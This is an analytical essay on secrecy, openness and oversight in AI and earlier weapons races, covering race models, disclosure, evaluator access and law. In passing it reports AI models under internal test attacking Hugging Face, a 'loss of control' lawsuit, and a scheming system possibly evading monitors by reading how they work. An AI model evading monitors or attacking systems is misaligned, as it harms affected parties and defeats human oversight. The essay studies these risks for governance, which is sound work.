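States that learn about each other's capabilities may compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but they may cut corners to win if they discover that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that when enmity was high, public information was more dangerous than private information if m was above about 6, because a small cut in safety could then decide the race. Below 6, public information was safer. Close rivals gain little from cutting corners if luck will probably decide the outcome, whereas a weak state that knows only its own capability still has a reason to gamble.

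They also considered a race in which the loser's experiments can cause a disaster too. Each state then bears a smaller share of the consequences of its own carelessness, so the risk rises. This version fits AI better than the original assumption, because an internal test can go wrong at any developer, not just the leader. The models that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were still in an internal test.

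Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He hoped to discourage the Americans, but he offered no proof and they sped up. By 1961 the Americans had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviets had four. The Soviet Union was only slightly ahead when it publicly demonstrated its technology with Sputnik, the first satellite, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race.

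These examples fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it. South Africa's neighbours had no nuclear programmes to speed up, and the superpowers already had thousands of warheads, so there may have been no race that secrecy could have prevented. The missile case counts against secrecy more clearly, because better information about the small Soviet arsenal would have removed the main reason for hurrying.

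Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in new fields and high near the end of a race. They recommend disclosing capabilities in the early stages and warn that unfounded hype can do harm by convincing rivals that a small lead will decide the race. The leading AI models have overtaken one another every few weeks since 2024, which suggests that small leads have mattered little so far. A small lead could matter a great deal if automated research let the leader widen it.

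A wide lead is not reliably safe either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model, found that a trailing state will not use a risky technology unless it catches up, provided the rivals are only moderately hostile or the trailing state is not very capable. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind made development less safe. If people in real laboratories react the same way, a leader could use its extra time to be careful while its followers became more reckless.

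### Bohr's case for an open world

Each team in these models chooses its safety level independently and cannot agree with the others to slow down. Openness might be most useful for making such an agreement possible.

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist whose ideas inspired Kantrowitz, learned of the atomic bomb project in 1943 after escaping from occupied Denmark. In July 1944 he wrote a memorandum to President Roosevelt warning of "a competition prepared in secrecy" between nations. He wanted America and Britain to raise the matter with their wartime allies, above all the Soviet Union, before the bomb was ready, because an offer made afterwards might look like a threat.

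In *Open Letter to the United Nations*, Bohr (1950) published parts of this memorandum and went further, calling for full mutual openness, in which every country would give the others access to information about its technical projects, including its military preparations. He thought barriers to information had distorted each side's view of the other's motives and so increased distrust. He also argued that offering openness would do some good even if the other side refused, because refusing would suggest that the other side lacked confidence in its own cause.

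Secret programmes have contributed to arms races, as Bohr feared. Many American physicists worked on the bomb because they feared Germany would build one first, although the German project was nowhere near completion. Soviet biologists competed with an American biological weapons programme that had already closed.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a similar problem mathematically among companies whose technology endangers everyone. If the danger is large compared with the profits, each company would like to stop, but only if its rivals stop too. When companies cannot reliably tell whether their rivals have stopped, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the others will give up first. So although news that a rival is close behind may make a developer hurry, proof that the rival has stopped lets it stop as well.

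Politicians never tried Bohr's idea. Roosevelt and Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, rejected it in September 1944 and agreed to have Bohr watched in case he leaked secrets. The Korean War began sixteen days after his open letter. Openness would also have demanded much more of the Soviet government, which hid far more from its own people and from foreigners than the American government did. Bohr accepted that some countries would have to change more than others.

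Bohr's proposal also depends on openness being mutual, because a country learns nothing about its enemy's weapons research by publishing its own. He was asking for much more than publication, since he wanted international control of every major technical project. The University of Copenhagen's *Open World Conference 2025*, held for the 75th anniversary of his letter, included the legitimate limits of openness among its topics.

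### Inventions that nobody can take back

Mutual openness might reassure governments, but it would not restrain one person who wanted to kill as many people as possible. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are inventions that do some harm, and a black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. People have not yet drawn a black ball, but they keep inventing things and cannot undo an invention once it is made.

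Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. He imagines that in 1933 Leo Szilard discovers how to set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Szilard wants other physicists to stop publishing research that points to the discovery, but few will listen unless he tells them why, and telling them would spread the secret. The government could close every physics department, but some of the physicists it sent home would wonder what the danger was and work it out, and sooner or later somebody would destroy a city.

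Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. He calls the present world "semi-anarchic" because governments cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make countries cooperate when their security is at stake, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them too. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. Such devastation could fall well short of an existential catastrophe, and he defines a separate version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophes.

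The risk from a dangerous invention depends heavily on how many people can use it. Suppose one person in a million would use it to attack a city in any given year. If a thousand people have the ability, the chance of an attack is about 0.1% a year. If a million people have it, the chance is 63%. Publishing the method could cause that increase overnight, and later secrecy would not reverse it.

But the story about Szilard also counts against relying on secrecy, because the secret gets out anyway. Bostrom therefore turns to governments, and argues that protection against every kind of black ball would require extremely effective policing, probably with constant surveillance, and much stronger global government. He also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that fewer people own the machines. He argues that nobody should be confident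 that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true.

The physicist Michael Nielsen takes the possibility seriously in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), where he uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for simple, cheap methods of causing immense destruction. He imagines a planet covered in grains of magnesium, with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide. Fire would be almost unknown there, and the inhabitants would think it impossible until they learned enough chemistry to start a fire that spread across the planet. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations for this example, but he uses it to argue that people may not recognise a vulnerability until they can trigger it.

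Revealing that a dangerous technology is possible can help others develop it, even without instructions. Nielsen recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that there was a very simple way to make a bomb but refused to describe it. Another physicist, Peter Zimmerman, read the interview and worked out a design. The design was not enough to build a bomb, because plutonium is hard to get. Nielsen thinks early warnings about AI backfired similarly by inspiring several power-hungry people to start what became the leading AI companies.

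He contrasts the hypothesis with a "friendly world", in which people are extremely unlikely to acquire abilities that make their destruction almost inevitable, even with today's weak governments. No experiment can determine which world we live in, because it would have to cover every technology people might ever invent. The hypothesis is a reason to think before publishing some kinds of research, but we can't learn from it which kinds, or how likely a black ball is.

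### Is concentrated power the cure?

Bostrom's remedy would give a government enormous power, and critics reply that governments caused many of the disasters that came closest to his threshold. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth of Cambodia's. A government that watched everyone in the world would need AI to analyse the recordings and would need powerful weapons to put down a rebellion, so it would have a reason to develop some of the most dangerous technologies itself. It would also have no rival to keep it in check.

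The same critics think faster progress can make the world safer because one invention can protect against another. Better vaccines would make an artificial virus less deadly. A government that restricted biology to prevent the virus might also delay the vaccine, and its rules would mostly restrain people who obey the law. This is a good argument against clumsy restrictions but a weaker one for speed, because the virus might come first and kill everyone before anyone could develop a vaccine.

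In 2021, Luke Kemp and the researcher Carla Zoe Cremer objected that some scholars of existential risk were willing to consider worldwide surveillance while treating dangerous technology as almost inevitable. They wanted more democratic control over which risks a society takes. Such control would address Kemp's complaint about unchecked power, but voters can choose a dangerous project too, especially if they fear that another country will finish it first.

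Nielsen asks whether people could design surveillance that detects preparations for mass murder but protects liberty at least as well as the present system does. Most existing surveillance has had little outside oversight, which he finds encouraging because it means nobody has tried some obvious improvements. He has no finished design, and he is "extremely uneasy" that technical solutions to technical dangers transfer power to the people who understand the technology.

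### What is known about misuse of open models

Publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned during training, is hard to reverse. A company can block a criminal from using a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a file that people have already copied. Anyone with the file can also retrain the model to answer requests it used to refuse.

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested how dangerous further training could make the model. Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company trained copies to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. They gave the biology version web access and practice on tasks related to creating biological threats, and trained the other version on hacking contests. Even after this training, the model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger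 in both fields. It might have let people do slightly more in biology than other open models did.

So that release probably made little difference to the danger. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and the result doesn't cover later models. Comparing a model with other open models can also miss a gradual increase in danger. If every developer releases a model that is only slightly more dangerous than the last, no single release looks important, yet after twenty releases the total change may be large.

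Developers can remove some dangerous knowledge before release. In a study published the same month, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts related to biological threats out of the training data for several models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small compared with leading systems. They then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training, and filtering did not harm their other abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, for example through a search tool.

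In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported that they had scanned the internet for 293 days and found about 175,000 computers running open models through a popular program called Ollama. They found hundreds of cases in which somebody had deliberately removed a model's safeguards. They could read the standing instructions of about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those instructions could enable serious harm.

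This is evidence of intention and opportunity more than of damage, because the researchers did not count crimes. They also saw only computers that their owners had left exposed, so they would have missed any that careful criminals had hidden. Criminals misuse closed models too, but the developers of those models can notice the misuse and close the account.

Hacking is the most urgent case, because open models are only a few months behind the best closed models at it. Secrecy can give defenders a head start, but it can't protect them for long.

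### One project or five?

The number of developers affects the risk even if nobody publishes anything. Suppose five projects each have an independent 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe in a year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%. Merging them into one project with a 1% risk would be much safer. The merger would fail to lower the total risk only if it made the remaining project almost five times as risky.

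The calculation assumes independence, which is unlikely. Projects that use the same published methods may have the same fault, as Bostrom points out. Projects that race against one another may all become more careless. With invented figures, these effects change the joint risk as follows:

| Five projects | Joint yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Independent risks of 1% each | 4.9% |
| Half of each project's 1% risk comes from a fault they all share | 3.0% |
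| All of each project's 1% risk comes from a fault they all share | 1.0% |
| Racing doubles each project's independent risk to 2% | 9.6% |

If all the danger came from a fault the projects shared, five projects would be no riskier than one. But if their faults were independent and racing doubled each project's risk, five projects could be almost ten times as risky as one unhurried project. A single project nine times as risky as the unhurried one would then still be the safer choice.

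A merger could make the remaining project riskier, because it would no longer have rivals who might notice its errors, and its staff might all have the same blind spots. The project would also be a better tool for seizing power. If five rival projects carried no risk of an irreversible takeover, an extra 4% yearly chance of one under the merged project would cancel the merger's advantage. Nobody knows the real figures, but a merger that looks five times safer in a calculation about accidents can easily lose that advantage once the calculation includes the risk of a takeover.

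Bostrom doubts some people's hope that several AI systems would protect humans by keeping one another in check. Fierce competition among modern humans did little to protect the Neanderthals. He expects that a balance between AI systems would be safer under a government strong enough to enforce the law.

A merger would also rarely leave just one project in the world. If the United States combined all its AI companies, China would still have its own, and might race harder against a single American project under government control. The merger would reduce the number of American projects from five to one but leave several foreign projects, so its benefit would be smaller than in the simple calculation.

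### Which information helps whom?

Bostrom thinks openness about safety methods is clearly good, as long as it does not reveal too much else. He also welcomes openness about a developer's goals and who makes its decisions, because rivals who trust those goals have less reason to hurry. He is more doubtful about openness about code and scientific methods, and thinks openness about capabilities has mixed effects.

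Even safety methods can have dangerous uses. A method that makes an AI system obey its owner would also help an owner planning a coup. And a scheming system might learn how to evade its monitors by reading a detailed description of them. These are reasons to keep some details private, but not to hide the results of safety tests.

| Kind of information | Whom disclosure mainly helps | When the answer may change |
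|---|---|---|
| Accidents and near misses | People working on safety | If others could exploit a weakness that nobody has repaired |
| Safety methods and test results | People working on safety | If they also explain how to evade a monitor or build a more powerful system |
| Goals and decision-making | The public, and rivals who want to cooperate | If rivals find the goals threatening |
| Proof that a developer has paused | Rivals who would also like to pause | If a rival uses the pause to get ahead |
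| Capabilities | Both sides | If rivals are close and a small lead could decide the race |
| Code and training methods | Rivals | If the ideas would soon spread anyway |
| Model weights | Users, rivals and attackers | If the model adds little to what people can already do |
| Methods for causing mass deaths | Attackers | If defenders need them, in which case a few trusted people can have them |

The last row follows Gregory Lewis's advice to share information with the people who can use it well. Capabilities are the hardest to classify. Disclosing them does little harm if Daniel Kokotajlo is right that AI companies are already racing about as hard as they can. But OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, so disclosure could still have made them less cautious.

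## What oversight is possible without publishing dangerous knowledge?

In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons and then taken them apart. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) read the programme's records, visited its buildings and compared the remaining uranium with the amount its plants had produced. They found no sign that South Africa was hiding anything, and their checks did not require them to publish how to build a bomb.

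An AI company could answer to outsiders in a similar way. Bostrom favors publishing some kinds of information and keeping others private, but private information can still go to people who can judge it. A company can publish information, share it confidentially with a regulator, or let cleared outsiders inspect on site.

### Who needs to know what

Public announcements are most useful after accidents, because victims can then repair the damage and other developers can look for the same fault. They also help against misuse of power, since voters and courts can't respond to abuses they don't know about. But the public can't check most of what a company says about an unreleased system.

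A confidential report to a regulator can describe such a system without alerting rivals. The regulator then has to act on the report, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether it has. The European Commission, for example, would not say when it received OpenAI's report on the German wiki.

Inspectors can read raw records and question staff, so they have the best chance of finding a mistake that the company has overlooked or prefers to ignore.

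| Failure | Telling the public | Telling a regulator in confidence | Letting cleared outsiders inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden capabilities | Helps if the company is honest, but may make rivals hurry | Works if reporting is compulsory | Works if inspectors can test unreleased systems |
| Uncorrected errors | Many critics, but little evidence for them to study | Weak unless the regulator has its own experts | The best of the three |
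| Unreported accidents | Warns victims and other developers | Useful while a weakness is still open to attack | Can find accidents that the company missed |
| Misuse of power | Voters, courts and employees can react | Weak if the regulator works for the person misusing power | Can find evidence, but somebody else has to act on it |

### Legislators who know but cannot tell

The US Congress has had permanent intelligence committees since the late 1970s. Their members can read secrets and influence the intelligence agencies' budgets. But they get most of their facts from the agencies, and they usually cannot tell voters what they have learned.

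In 2003 the White House briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller on a secret warrantless wiretapping programme. Rockefeller could not discuss it with his staff or a lawyer, and he complained in a handwritten letter to Vice-President Dick Cheney that he could not evaluate the programme alone. Ten years later Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not wittingly. Wyden knew from secret briefings that this was false, but he could not say so. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked evidence of the collection three months later, and in 2015 Congress ended the agency's bulk collection of phone records.

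Committees do better when they have staff, time and documents. Senate investigators went through more than six million pages about the CIA's secret prisons, where interrogators had tortured terrorism suspects. In 2014 the committee published a summary of about 500 pages and kept the full report, more than ten times as long, secret. Readers learned what the CIA had done and how it had misled its overseers, but the prisons had closed years earlier. A five-year investigation would be little use for overseeing an AI system that its developer replaces every few months.

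### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The IAEA has its own scientists and instruments, so it relies less on briefings. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must let its inspectors check that nobody is diverting nuclear material to make bombs.

South Africa is one of the agency's clearest successes, but its government wanted the inspectors to succeed. It had given up its weapons and hoped to end its isolation, so it handed over records that inspectors could hardly have found on their own. Iraq, by contrast, hid its weapons work from inspectors. They regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad in the 1980s and found Iraq's declared uranium in order, while Iraq was working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same site. The inspectors did not search those buildings because their job was to check declared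 material.

IAEA inspectors discovered the full extent of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers. Even then, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while one team was photographing lorries that carried enrichment equipment. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and lets them take samples of dust, which can contain traces of enriched uranium for years.

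Inspectors of AI companies would have to rely heavily on the companies' own computer records. Copying a model leaves no physical trace like the uranium dust that nuclear inspectors can test for, and a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever it is training.

Finding a violation may not be enough either. In 1992 the IAEA's samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused inspectors' requests for further access and tested a bomb in 2006.

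### Reporting from inside

Employees can reveal things that no inspector would think to ask about, but they risk their careers by doing so and, if the work is secret, their freedom. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, complained through official channels about a wasteful surveillance project and later spoke to a journalist. In 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act. The case collapsed the following year, and he pleaded guilty to a minor computer offence, but by then he had lost his career.

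California's 2025 AI law protects employees who assess or manage catastrophic risks when they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to deal with it. The law does not list independent evaluators among the recipients of these reports.

This gap may already matter. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. If he is right, evaluators will learn less from OpenAI's staff, whatever the reason for the firings.

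### What the law requires in December 2026

No American federal law makes AI companies disclose their internal systems, so the main rules come from the European Union and a few states.

| Law | Main duties | Start | Does it reach systems used only inside a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable general-purpose models, reduce major risks and report serious incidents | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Mostly not |
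| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | January 2026 | Yes, mainly through confidential summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | Yes, through the framework |
| Illinois's audit law | Undergo an annual audit | 2028 | Only where the rules under audit cover them |

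The duties in the EU's act apply to models that a company places on the European market. The act's preamble excludes models used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release would probably fall outside the rules. For models on the market, the Commission can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and request access to the source code. Its officials must protect trade secrets.

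California's law goes further by covering developers' internal use of their models. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their published frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from that use. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. They can remove trade secrets and dangerous details from the public documents if they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

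The rules on accidents are weaker. A developer normally has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal might not have qualified. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026.

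California's separate law on AI auditors regulates the auditors but does not by itself give them access to a developer's internal systems. New York's rules on frameworks are close to California's, but its deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter. Illinois's audits could be more valuable than either state's reports because an auditor can check whether a company keeps its promises, though the audits will be much less valuable if those promises are vague.

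Courts can also force companies to hand over documents. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Courts can impose consequences that voluntary evaluators cannot, but lawsuits usually begin after the damage is done.

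### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI promised more access than the law requires. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it.

Anthropic has done much of what it promised. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it had begun to give METR "employee-like access". Six METR employees have office space, company computers and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow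 redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

OpenAI announced agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run of one kind. Apollo has four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.

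Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, has published the terms of its assessment pilot with OpenAI in unusual detail. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of which is internal, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that this is not comparable to "employee-level" access. The agreement also forbids Transluce to publish results about internal-only models. A committee of the board of OpenAI's foundation will receive the complete findings, so the public will have to trust that committee about the models the public knows least about.

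In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of Altman's pledge. He points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than the pledge. The pilot may still lead to something better, since OpenAI and Transluce intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027.

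The White House accord covers more companies but demands less. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the one-page accord, which calls for internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and a board committee to review the results. The accord has no formal means of enforcement, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Most of it still consists of promises. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

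METR's earlier work shows that outside reviewers can find serious faults in a safety argument and describe them publicly without publishing the secrets behind it. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report that assessed, among other things, the danger from automated AI research. METR (2026) reviewed that part and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. The report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, some of which METR had seen through other work with Anthropic.

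This review was also limited, because METR did not assess whether Anthropic had been right to leave the evidence out (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). Readers could learn that the argument was weak, but not whether Anthropic withheld more than necessary.

### Who controls the inspection?

Companies that choose and pay their own inspectors may get lenient ones. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment, published in 2013, suggests that this kind of capture is a serious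 problem but that regulators can reduce it fairly cheaply.

AI companies have not adopted that system. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, although the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research* page, but it accepts free access and computing credit, so it still depends on the companies' goodwill.

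The company may also decide what the evaluators see. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to and can withhold information for reasons including security and intellectual property. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The inspectors in Iraq had the same problem, though Apollo can at least tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

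Who chooses the evidence can matter more than how much of it inspectors see. Suppose 20 of 10,000 test records reveal a dangerous fault, and inspectors have time to read 500. They have a 64% chance of reading at least one of the 20 if they choose the records at random, but a company making the selection could leave out all 20.

Inspectors could let AI systems read everything, but they would then need to trust those systems. METR and Redwood used AI agents this way after the Hugging Face attack because they had a lot of material and little time. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' analyses were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

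Access to a company's models is also different from access to the company itself. Between February and March 2026, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk that agents might cause harm inside the companies developing them. This testing did not prevent the Hugging Face attack in July, which resulted partly from how OpenAI ran its own tests. Separate open programmes like those Kantrowitz proposed could help by letting academics study in public how agents escape from tests.

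Companies worry most about leaks. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they feared evaluators would take secrets to rivals, and discussed having employees watch the evaluators work. The fear has some basis, since American intelligence used a UN weapons inspection team in Iraq as cover for spying in the 1990s, which gave Iraq an excuse to obstruct the team. But six evaluators add very little to the risk, because thousands of employees could already leak secrets. The fear is harder to dismiss for a scheme as large as Kokotajlo's, with at least ten thousand researchers.

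Companies can use leaks as an excuse to control bad news. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators published, according to Reuters' sources. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. There are good reasons for some delay before publication. OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix a problem first, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A fixed deadline would keep the company from postponing publication indefinitely.

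Inspections could also slow a careful company while its rivals continue. Leads in AI are so short that a developer that waited for a six-week inspection before every release would often lose first place. Evaluators who work alongside the staff don't need to delay anything unless they find a serious fault. The company should then stop, and it will be more willing to do so if its competitors face the same rule. A state law can apply that rule to companies that do business in the state, but not to a secret project in China.

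### A single project with built-in brakes

A government could end the race between its own AI companies by replacing them with one project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the United States might make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether it should create one. The project could use one set of danger limits without the risk that a less careful American company would overtake it. It might also protect its models better, since private companies may be unable to stop spies from powerful states without the government's help.

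Her main safeguard is a board of civilian technical experts with legal authority from Congress. Before each major step, including any internal deployment, the project's staff would have to convince a supermajority of the board that the step was safe. The president could order a halt but could not override a vote against going ahead. Manhattan Project scientists had much less influence. In 1945 a panel of four physicists could only advise the committee that discussed how to use the atomic bomb, and Szilard's petition against using it on Japan had no effect.

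Staff who saw an immediate danger could stop a training run themselves, as workers at Toyota can stop the production line by pulling a cord. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. An employee who disagreed with a safety decision could stay anonymous while a representative argued the case before a panel. A special inspector general would check whether the project followed its own rules, and a separate team would estimate the risk without having to defend the project's decisions.

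These measures would address several faults of earlier secret projects. In the A-12 programme, for example, managers ignored analysts who had judged the costs correctly. A formal right to appeal might have helped those analysts, but only if the people hearing the appeal were independent.

The plan's weak point is the board's independence. Hastings-Woodhouse models the board partly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. President Trump dismissed one of that commission's members in June 2025, after dismissing more than a dozen inspectors general in January. A president who wanted to misuse the project could try to dismiss the board's members too.

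The board would also judge only a system's technical safety, with no vote on how the government used it. Hastings-Woodhouse excludes the danger of concentrated power from her report. An AI system that perfectly obeyed a president planning a coup could pass every safety test she describes. Congress would need to set separate rules about who could give the system orders, and courts would need to be able to enforce them.

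She also doubts that anyone will be able to prove a very advanced system safe before training it, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. The project would have to pause while foreign rivals continued. She therefore proposes a separate team to develop ways of verifying an international agreement, such as monitoring chips. This work needs less secrecy than the AI itself, so other countries could take part.

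### Can the government classify AI research?

A government project could keep its own work secret, but stopping private researchers in the United States from publishing theirs would be much harder. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to treat a classification scheme as a "classic prior restraint", a government order that forbids speech before it happens. Courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment. To defend one, the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. That would be difficult for an abstract paper on training methods, because any harm might be years away and would depend on how other people used the paper.

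Congress would also have to pass a new law. The nearest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists. But there were always barriers to building a bomb besides secrecy about designs, whereas many companies already have the chips to use a new AI method.

Mark and Scher think a licensing system would have a better chance in court. The government could require approval before a company trained or released a powerful model. The First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. A licence could also require inspection, and researchers would remain free to publish their ideas and criticise one another. The main legal difficulty would be speed, because agencies often take years to write rules and AI companies release new models every few months.

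In 1979 the US government persuaded a judge to block the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The writer, Howard Morland, had put it together from unclassified sources and interviews. Six months later a newspaper printed similar information and the government dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the government can classify an idea that someone has worked out on their own.

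## Is this a distinct existential risk or a cause of other risks?

Secrecy seems to matter mainly through its effect on the chance of other disasters, such as a nuclear war, an epidemic or an AI accident. The American government tried to suppress Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb because such bombs can destroy cities. Nobody thought that a magazine, or a court order against one, could end civilisation by itself. Doctors treat smoking in a similar way. They list lung cancer and heart disease as causes of death, and separately estimate how many of those deaths there would be if nobody smoked.

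### Ord's formula

Toby Ord borrowed this way of counting from research on global health. In *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk, f is the level of some condition, such as the chance of a war between great powers, and X is an existential catastrophe. The lowest level that people could achieve is f_min, and today's level is f_sq (for "status quo"). The condition's contribution to existential risk is then

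Pr(X | f = f_sq) − Pr(X | f = f_min)

The amount a condition adds to the risk of a catastrophe is the probability of a catastrophe as things stand, minus the probability if people reduced the condition as far as they could. Comparing today's level of the condition with its highest possible level, f_max, shows how much worse the risk could get.

Ord put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. He guessed that a tenth of it would disappear if the great powers were certain to stay at peace. Great-power war therefore contributes about 1.7 percentage points, the difference between 16.7% and 15%. That is more than most of the specific risks he examined, according to the passages quoted in *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes. But *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that Ord asked readers to trust his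 estimates only to the right order of magnitude. A small difference between two such estimates is even less certain.

Secrecy is harder to put into the formula than war because it has no obvious unit. Researchers could measure it by the length of a secret lead in months, or by the share of accidents that outsiders never hear about. These measures can move in opposite directions, since a company may announce its achievements sooner while hiding more of its accidents.

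The formula also has to compare the risk under a condition with the risk if people changed that condition. Comparing secret laboratories with open ones doesn't show this difference, since governments often hide work because it is dangerous. Weapons laboratories are more secretive and more dangerous than botanical gardens, but publishing weapons designs would not make the laboratories as safe as the gardens.

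In a later update, Ord separated actions that change a risk from discoveries that change only what people believe about it. For example, efforts to cut emissions lowered the risk from climate change. Evidence that the climate is less sensitive to emissions than scientists had feared showed that the risk had been lower all along. The difference is easy to miss with secrets, because when an employee reveals a dangerous experiment, the public's estimate of the risk goes up even though the risk itself has probably gone down.

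### Weak points in society

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, thought that researchers paid too much attention to single spectacular events. They borrowed a formula from the study of natural disasters:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

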